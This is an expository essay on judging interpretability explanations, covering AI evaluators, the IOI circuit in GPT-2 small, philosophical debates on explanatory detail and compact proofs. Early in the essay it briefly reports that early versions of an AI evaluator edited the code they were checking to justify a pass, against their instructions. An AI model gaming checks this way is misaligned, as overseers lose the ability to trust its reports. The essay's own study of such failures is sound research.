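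Bai and colleagues also tested an evaluator that could read only the written report, and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human graders fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. Surprisingly, these evaluators were too harsh rather than too trusting, partly because they had to decide whether code works without running it. The acronym study is better evidence of what a reader would miss, since a reader could not tell from the report that the score came from only 20 examples.

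The full evaluator also made mistakes. Early versions sometimes edited the code they were checking to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade this. Its tests of generalisation could be shallow, for instance when it checked only whether the early layers of another model did something similar.

Rerunning the code also can't reveal results that the author left out. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpretability in genomics. They found that 86% used only one interpretability method and most reported just one to three successful examples. The papers typically did not report failures or how many other examples the researchers had examined.

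### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards that an interpretation should meet before anyone relies on it to evaluate a model. It should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and on somewhat different data. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do under untested conditions.

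They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and in the data used to study it, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or it might respond to men. Both interpretations fit the data and could turn up on every run, but they lead to different predictions about sentences where the doctor is a woman or the man has another job.

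Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which answer through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method in the table meets all three standards. These ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and an individual claim can do better or worse than its method. For example, attention patterns fail all three standards, but a claim that a head attends to the previous token is easy to disprove, if it is false, by looking at where the head attends.

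Lee and colleagues do not rate circuits, though they think causal methods generally produce more testable claims. The IOI account has passed one predictive test, which used sentences that mention "Mary" a second time.

### Grading an invented report claim by claim

Suppose an AI agent writes this report on GPT-2 small:

> (1) A circuit of 26 attention heads chooses the right name. (2) Its name mover heads copy the name they attend to. (3) The S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, mainly by signalling its position. (4) Without the three name movers, the model could not do the task. (5) The MLP layers play no part. (6) The negative name movers keep the model from being overconfident. (7) The circuit also explains the model's mistakes. (8) It works for any sentence about two people.

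Most of these claims sound plausible, and several resemble the published account. The table compares them with the results of Wang and colleagues and, for claim 7, those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The 26 heads choose the name | The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when mean values replace the other heads | Supported for this type of ablation |
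| 2. Name movers copy names | The attended name is among their top five candidates over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head | Supported |
| 3. The signal is mainly position | Reversing the position signal makes the model favour the wrong name, while reversing the name signal does not | Supported |
| 4. The name movers are necessary | Ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 5% | False |
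| 5. MLP layers play no part | The model can't do the task when researchers ablate all the MLP layers after the first | False |
| 6. Negative heads limit overconfidence | None, since Wang and colleagues offer this as a guess | Untested |
| 7. The circuit explains mistakes | It reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors | False |
| 8. It works for any such sentence | The main tests used 15 templates, and the researchers do not fully understand what happens when a sentence mentions Mary again | Unsupported |

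An LLM judge that matched the agent's descriptions of the heads to the published ones would probably accept claim 6 along with claims 2 and 3, because the published account includes the guess about overconfidence. It might skip claims 5, 7 and 8, which are not about the role of any one group of heads. An evaluator that reran the agent's code would catch claim 4 only if the agent had ablated all three name movers together.

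A reader who knew only that three of the eight claims were supported would not know which ones to rely on. Claim 4 would mislead someone who wanted to stop the behaviour by removing the name movers, and claim 7 would mislead someone investigating the model's errors.

The agent could correct most of the report by claiming less. Claim 4 could become "Ablating the three name movers has little effect, because backup heads take over." Claims 7 and 8 could become one statement that the account covers sentences from the 15 templates when the model answers correctly. The agent would need to run an experiment to test claim 6. If the claim is true, ablating the negative name movers should make the model give wrong names higher probabilities when it makes a mistake.

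## Does adding circuit detail improve or degrade an explanation?

The invented report on GPT-2 small improved when its author claimed less. But one of the corrections added a detail, the backup heads that take over from the name movers. So the effect of extra detail depends on what the author adds.

An author can add detail by naming more parts, dividing the parts more finely, or saying more about what they do. Each addition can be true and relevant, true but irrelevant, or false. The table shows invented additions to a one-sentence report on the email network: "Part A detects 'invoice', and the network then flags the email."

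| Addition | True and relevant | True but irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parts | Part B also detects "invoice" and can trigger the flag alone | Part C detects French text | Part C blocks the flag for emails in French |
| Finer parts | One neuron in A responds to "invoice" and another to "invoices" | A consists of neurons 112 to 151 | A single neuron in A does all the work |
| More description | A ignores the word in subject lines | A is slightly more active for "INVOICE", but far above the threshold either way | A ignores "INVOICE" in capitals |

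False circuit detail makes a report less true, and Karvonen and colleagues found that confident but wrong specifics made strong AI readers less accurate. True detail is harder to judge because its relevance depends on the question. For example, neuron numbers don't help anyone predict which emails a network will flag, but an engineer who wants to ablate part of the network needs them.

### The philosophers' debate about detail

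Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about explanations in general. The "new mechanists" hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts, activities and organisation responsible for it. Critics accuse them of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better.

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley, 2020) gives examples for and against adding detail. The mechanist Darden warns that "filler terms" can make an incomplete account look complete. In a circuit report, "this head processes the name" would be a filler term. On the other side, Putnam asked why a square peg with one-inch sides won't go through a round hole one inch across. The shapes explain this well, and listing the position of every molecule seems to explain it worse.

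Craver, another leading mechanist, denies the accusation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. The notes point out that this raises the question of how to think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should achieve.

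Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller reply in 2020. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast, such as why one thing happened and not another. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, describe a procedure based on this idea. Suppose the question is why a nerve cell's signal peaks at 30 millivolts and not higher:

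1. Describe the mechanism that produces the actual signal.
2. Describe the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Find the mechanism from step 2 that is most similar to the actual one.
4. List the differences between these two, keeping only those that hold for every mechanism in step 2.

The final list is the explanation. Krickel and colleagues present the procedure as an ideal, since real research is messier.

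If the question about the IOI sentence is why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", the explanation can leave out whatever makes the model predict a name at all, because that would be the same in both cases. That part of the computation is relevant if the question is why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "the". Researchers make a similar choice of contrast when they decide between zero and mean ablation.

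The procedure can also favour an abstract explanation. Krickel and colleagues discuss a study in which Alzheimer's patients had poorer cognitive scores when their normally highly connected brain regions had lost more connections. They argue that listing every region and connection in each patient's brain would add nothing relevant, because what matters is the loss the patients share. The same could be true of the copying circuits Bayat Makou and colleagues found, which had different edges but seemed to share one mechanism.

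One could still object that this standard pushes explanations towards ever lower levels. If the S-inhibition heads are relevant, the matrices inside them seem relevant too, and then so do the individual weights. Krickel and colleagues agree that an explanation of spatial memory should not have to go down to fundamental physics. Step 4 is meant to prevent this by removing low-level details from the list, since they usually differ from one contrasting mechanism to the next. But it works only if researchers know what the contrasting mechanisms have in common, and they know only a few of the ways a language model could have given another answer.

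### When leaving something out adds information

Bradley instead proposes that omitting a detail improves an explanation only when the omission makes the explanation more informative, as can happen when the detail is in an "if" clause.

Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anyone else's cough would have been just as annoying. Bradley splits the explanation into a basis, which states what happened, and a link, which connects it to the result. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a better link than "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it implies the sentence about Bob and also covers everyone else. But "Bob coughed" is a more informative basis than "someone coughed". The best explanation therefore mentions Bob in the basis and not in the link.

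In an IOI report, the basis might be "'John' occurs twice and 'Mary' once." The link should leave out the particular names, as in "If one of the two names occurs twice, the model gives the other." This version covers more cases, so it is easier to refute. The rule fails for GPT-2 small on 0.7% of the standard sentences, so a careful author would add "almost always".

A more general term can also leave a step in the explanation empty. Bradley cites Molière's joke that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Similarly, "The model copies the name because it has name mover heads" explains nothing unless the report also includes a way to recognise such a head, for instance by where it attends and which logits it raises.

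Bradley thinks the basis should contain as much detail as possible. Someone who asks why Socrates died might learn that he drank poison, then that the poison was hemlock, then how hemlock paralyses muscles, and so on down to physics. In Bradley's view, every answer improves the explanation, and so would even the fact that Socrates held the cup in his left hand. Someone who believes that a god gives an antidote to everyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand would need to know which hand Socrates used.

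Bradley accepts that too much detail can make an explanation less useful to a particular person, but treats this as a practical matter, separate from the explanation's objective quality. This separation is a problem for anyone writing an interpretability report, because the longest true report is always best by the objective standard, yet the author still has to decide what to leave out for the reader.

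### A complete trace of the computation

The longest true report would be a trace of every calculation the network makes on an input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation". GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so its trace for one 15-word sentence would contain over a billion multiplications and take more than 30 years to read at one per second without a break.

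A trace of every calculation a network performs on a sentence is accurate, and even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But it does not show which calculations matter, or what the network would do with another sentence. *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (Miłkowski, 2016) describes the same danger for models of the brain, known as Bonini's paradox. If scientists refuse to simplify, their model may become as complex as the thing they wanted to explain.

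Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the trace to illustrate their Explanatory Virtues Framework, a set of criteria for choosing between explanations. The criteria come from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The table lists the main criteria and how the trace rates on each.

| Virtue | Meaning | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable | Yes |
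| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that could easily fail | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Some test could show that it is wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself | Yes |
| Simplicity | It is short or has few elements | No |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together, not just one at a time | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it | No |
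| Being hard to vary | No small change would make it fit better without making it more complex | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks | No |

Some researchers consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. A trace has none of these, so they conclude that it is a valid explanation but not a good one.

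### Weighing accuracy against simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of the virtues mathematically. Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability of the observed data x if explanation E is true. Co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio of this probability to the product of the probabilities of the separate observations. Suppose an explanation predicts that two heads will attend to the same name, but gives each of two names an even chance. The probability that both heads attend to "Mary" is 0.5. If the heads were unrelated, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ratio is 2, so the explanation gains one bit of co-explanation by linking the two observations.

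To decide whether a detail is worth adding, the most useful formula is the one for being hard to vary. A good explanation should be at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Suppose an extra sentence adds 10 bits of complexity and improves the prediction for each prompt by an average of 0.002 bits. Over 100 prompts the gain is 0.2 bits, so the sentence is not worth its cost. Over 10,000 prompts the gain is 20 bits, and now it is. The formula therefore balances detail against the amount of data to explain. It takes no account of how much a reader can absorb.

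The result also depends on how researchers measure simplicity. They could use the number of parts an explanation mentions, the length of its text, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. "Every attention head in the model" refers to 144 parts in six words, while a list of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit refers to fewer parts but is longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that finding the right measure for interpretability is an open problem.

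Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit analysis highly on accuracy and falsifiability, moderately on simplicity, and poorly on fruitfulness, co-explanation and lawfulness. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, even when related tasks share parts. The ratings follow a published rubric but are still judgements. Of the methods they rate, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most positive about compact proofs, which Jaburi has also worked on.

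### Compact proofs

A compact proof turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model, such as "this model answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly." Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a very long time and uses no understanding of how the model works. Someone with that understanding should be able to prove a similar result with much less calculation.

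Researchers can judge an explanation by the length of its proof and the tightness of its bound, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the model's true accuracy. A false explanation leads to a weaker bound, not a false guarantee, because the proof has to allow for every difference between the explanation and the model.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head. The models receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They found that the head attends more strongly to larger numbers, with attention rising by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to. They turned this account into 102 proof strategies. The table shows average results for four of them, measuring proof length by the amount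 of calculation.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the model's three internal paths separately and assume the worst order of the numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also use the head's preference for larger numbers | 70.2% | 2.1 million | 8,000 |
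| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the paths | 34.9% | 2.1 million | 8,000 |

The last column gives the estimated number of values a person would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions. The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues achieved this by showing that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the longer list of sequences built from them.

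Using more of the explanation made the proofs shorter but the bounds looser, because the explanation is only approximately true of the models. For proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. These results suggest that adding a true and relevant detail should shorten the proof or tighten the bound. An irrelevant detail should do neither, and a false one should loosen the bound by increasing the gap between explanation and model.

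A proof may still need to discuss a part that barely affects the model, to show that the part is harmless. For example, the path that runs directly from the last input number to the output makes almost no difference to these models. Yet when Gross and colleagues used a cruder bound for this path, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%.

This happens because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything it does not explain. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", in contrast to ablation with average or sampled values. Suppose ten parts each add a random error of +1 or −1. The total is typically about 3 in size, but a proof without information about how the errors combine has to allow for 10. In their models, allowing for the worst combination of small errors in several matrices gave a bound far larger than the true total error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross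 and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in real networks. If so, a good explanation of a large model could still fail to yield a useful proof.

### What has followed from compact proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of added detail improving an explanation. Wu and colleagues studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects, such as two shuffles of five cards, into one. Two earlier teams had given conflicting accounts of these networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to write a more complete account.

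They then turned the accounts into proofs. For networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models, and checking it was three times as fast as trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, so the extra detail was worth including, at least for those models. A weak guarantee for the others could mean that the account is wrong about them or that the proof method underestimates their accuracy.

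*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied the approach to an MLP that helps a network do clock-like addition. The neurons together approximate an integral, like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. This account gave useful bounds on the MLP's output, and the calculation required grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

In both cases, researchers had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the work with a crosscoder, a second network that describes activations in several layers using one shared set of features. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model. Much of the error arises when several features influence the same neuron, because the proof would have to account for how they interact.

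The researchers then trained crosscoders to reduce these interactions. In one layer of a small model that writes children's stories, they kept only the strongest feature for each neuron on each token. The crosscoder trained this way retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. So the amount of detail an explanation needs depends partly on how researchers divide the model into parts.

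*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that searches for circuits that are provably faithful over a continuous range of inputs and replacement values, and provably minimal. The method relies on neural network verification software, which still can't handle the most advanced models.

### What happens to the scores as circuits grow

Ablation scores do not always rise as an explanation becomes more complete. In the PIE study, including more features raised the faithfulness score for IOI, but Wang and colleagues' full circuit matched the model's logit difference less closely than their smaller one did.

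Including parts that oppose the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, makes a circuit's CPR worse, but a report that omits them misdescribes the model. Similarly, the 63-node extension by Zhang and colleagues lost a few right answers but reproduced most of the model's errors.

Scores can also fall when an author describes the same parts more fully. In causal scrubbing, each added claim allows more replacements, so a lower score does not mean the claim made the explanation worse. Adding missing details can instead raise the score, as it did in Redwood Research's work on induction.

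Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were more specific to a task than circuits of larger components, but less consistent across prompts. A report about neurons may therefore explain one answer well but apply to few others.

### Three reports on the same behaviour

Three invented reports on IOI illustrate how the criteria can come apart:

- **Report A** describes Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit. Early heads detect that "John" is a repeat, and S-inhibition heads use this to make three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.
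- **Report B** describes all 26 heads. It adds that the signal is mainly about position, that two negative heads lower the right name's logit, and that eight backup heads can replace the name movers. It limits the account to the 15 templates and to prompts the model gets right.
- **Report C** contains everything in B and adds a table showing where each of the other 118 heads attends at every word of the example sentence.

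| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: gap from the model's logit difference | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0, because it names every head |
| Relevance | All the parts matter | All the parts matter, some only slightly | Does not say which of the 118 extra heads matter |
| Use for predicting the next word in a standard sentence | Little, since the answer is obvious | Little | Little |
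| Use for predicting the effect of ablating the name movers | Misleading, since it suggests that the behaviour would collapse | Good, since it mentions the backup heads | As good as B, if the reader finds the right passage |

C scores highest on sufficiency and B lowest, although B seems the best report for most purposes. C's perfect score is trivial, because the test leaves all the heads in place. Some of the extra heads in C must matter, since together they account for the gap that B leaves. But a reader learns little from the table, because knowing where these heads attend does not show what effect they have.

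A may be enough for a reader who wants only a rough idea of how the model chooses a name, but it is misleading when used to plan an intervention. The two rows on usefulness are judgements based on each report's content, and only a test with readers could confirm them.

### An experiment on detail and prediction

The tests by Mayne and colleagues, Hong and Roth, and Karvonen and colleagues compared readers with and without various explanations, but did not vary the amount of circuit detail. A direct experiment would give different groups of readers different versions of the same report:

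1. no report
2. a short, correct report
3. the short report with true and relevant detail
4. the short report with the same amount of true but irrelevant detail
5. the short report with the same amount of false detail

Researchers would decide beforehand which details are relevant. For example, they could count a detail as relevant only if changing the part or property it describes changes at least one of the outcomes they will ask about. The fourth group controls for length. Without it, a poor result for the third group could mean either that the detail confused readers or that they got tired of reading. Researchers should test more parts, finer parts and more description in separate versions of the experiment, because each could have a different effect.

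The outcome would be the share of correct predictions readers make about new prompts and interventions. Some questions should depend on the added detail, such as what happens when researchers ablate the name movers. Readers of the longer, relevant report ought to do better on these, but that would show only that they had found the information. The other questions should be ones that the short report already answers, because any harm from extra detail would show up there.

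The added detail counts as degrading the explanation if the third group does worse than the second on questions that the short report answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If the fourth group does just as badly, length is the likely cause. If only the third group does worse, readers are probably misapplying true information. A report could also help with interventions while making ordinary predictions worse, so researchers should give both results, not just their average.

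People and AI readers should take the test separately. Many people in Baer and colleagues' experiment could not use even fully correct explanations, whereas a strong AI reader may handle a long report well but trust its false details. If people's scores varied as much as in that experiment, detecting a difference of a few points could take over 600 people across the five groups. The experiment should also cover several circuits, since a result from one circuit might depend on how its report was written.
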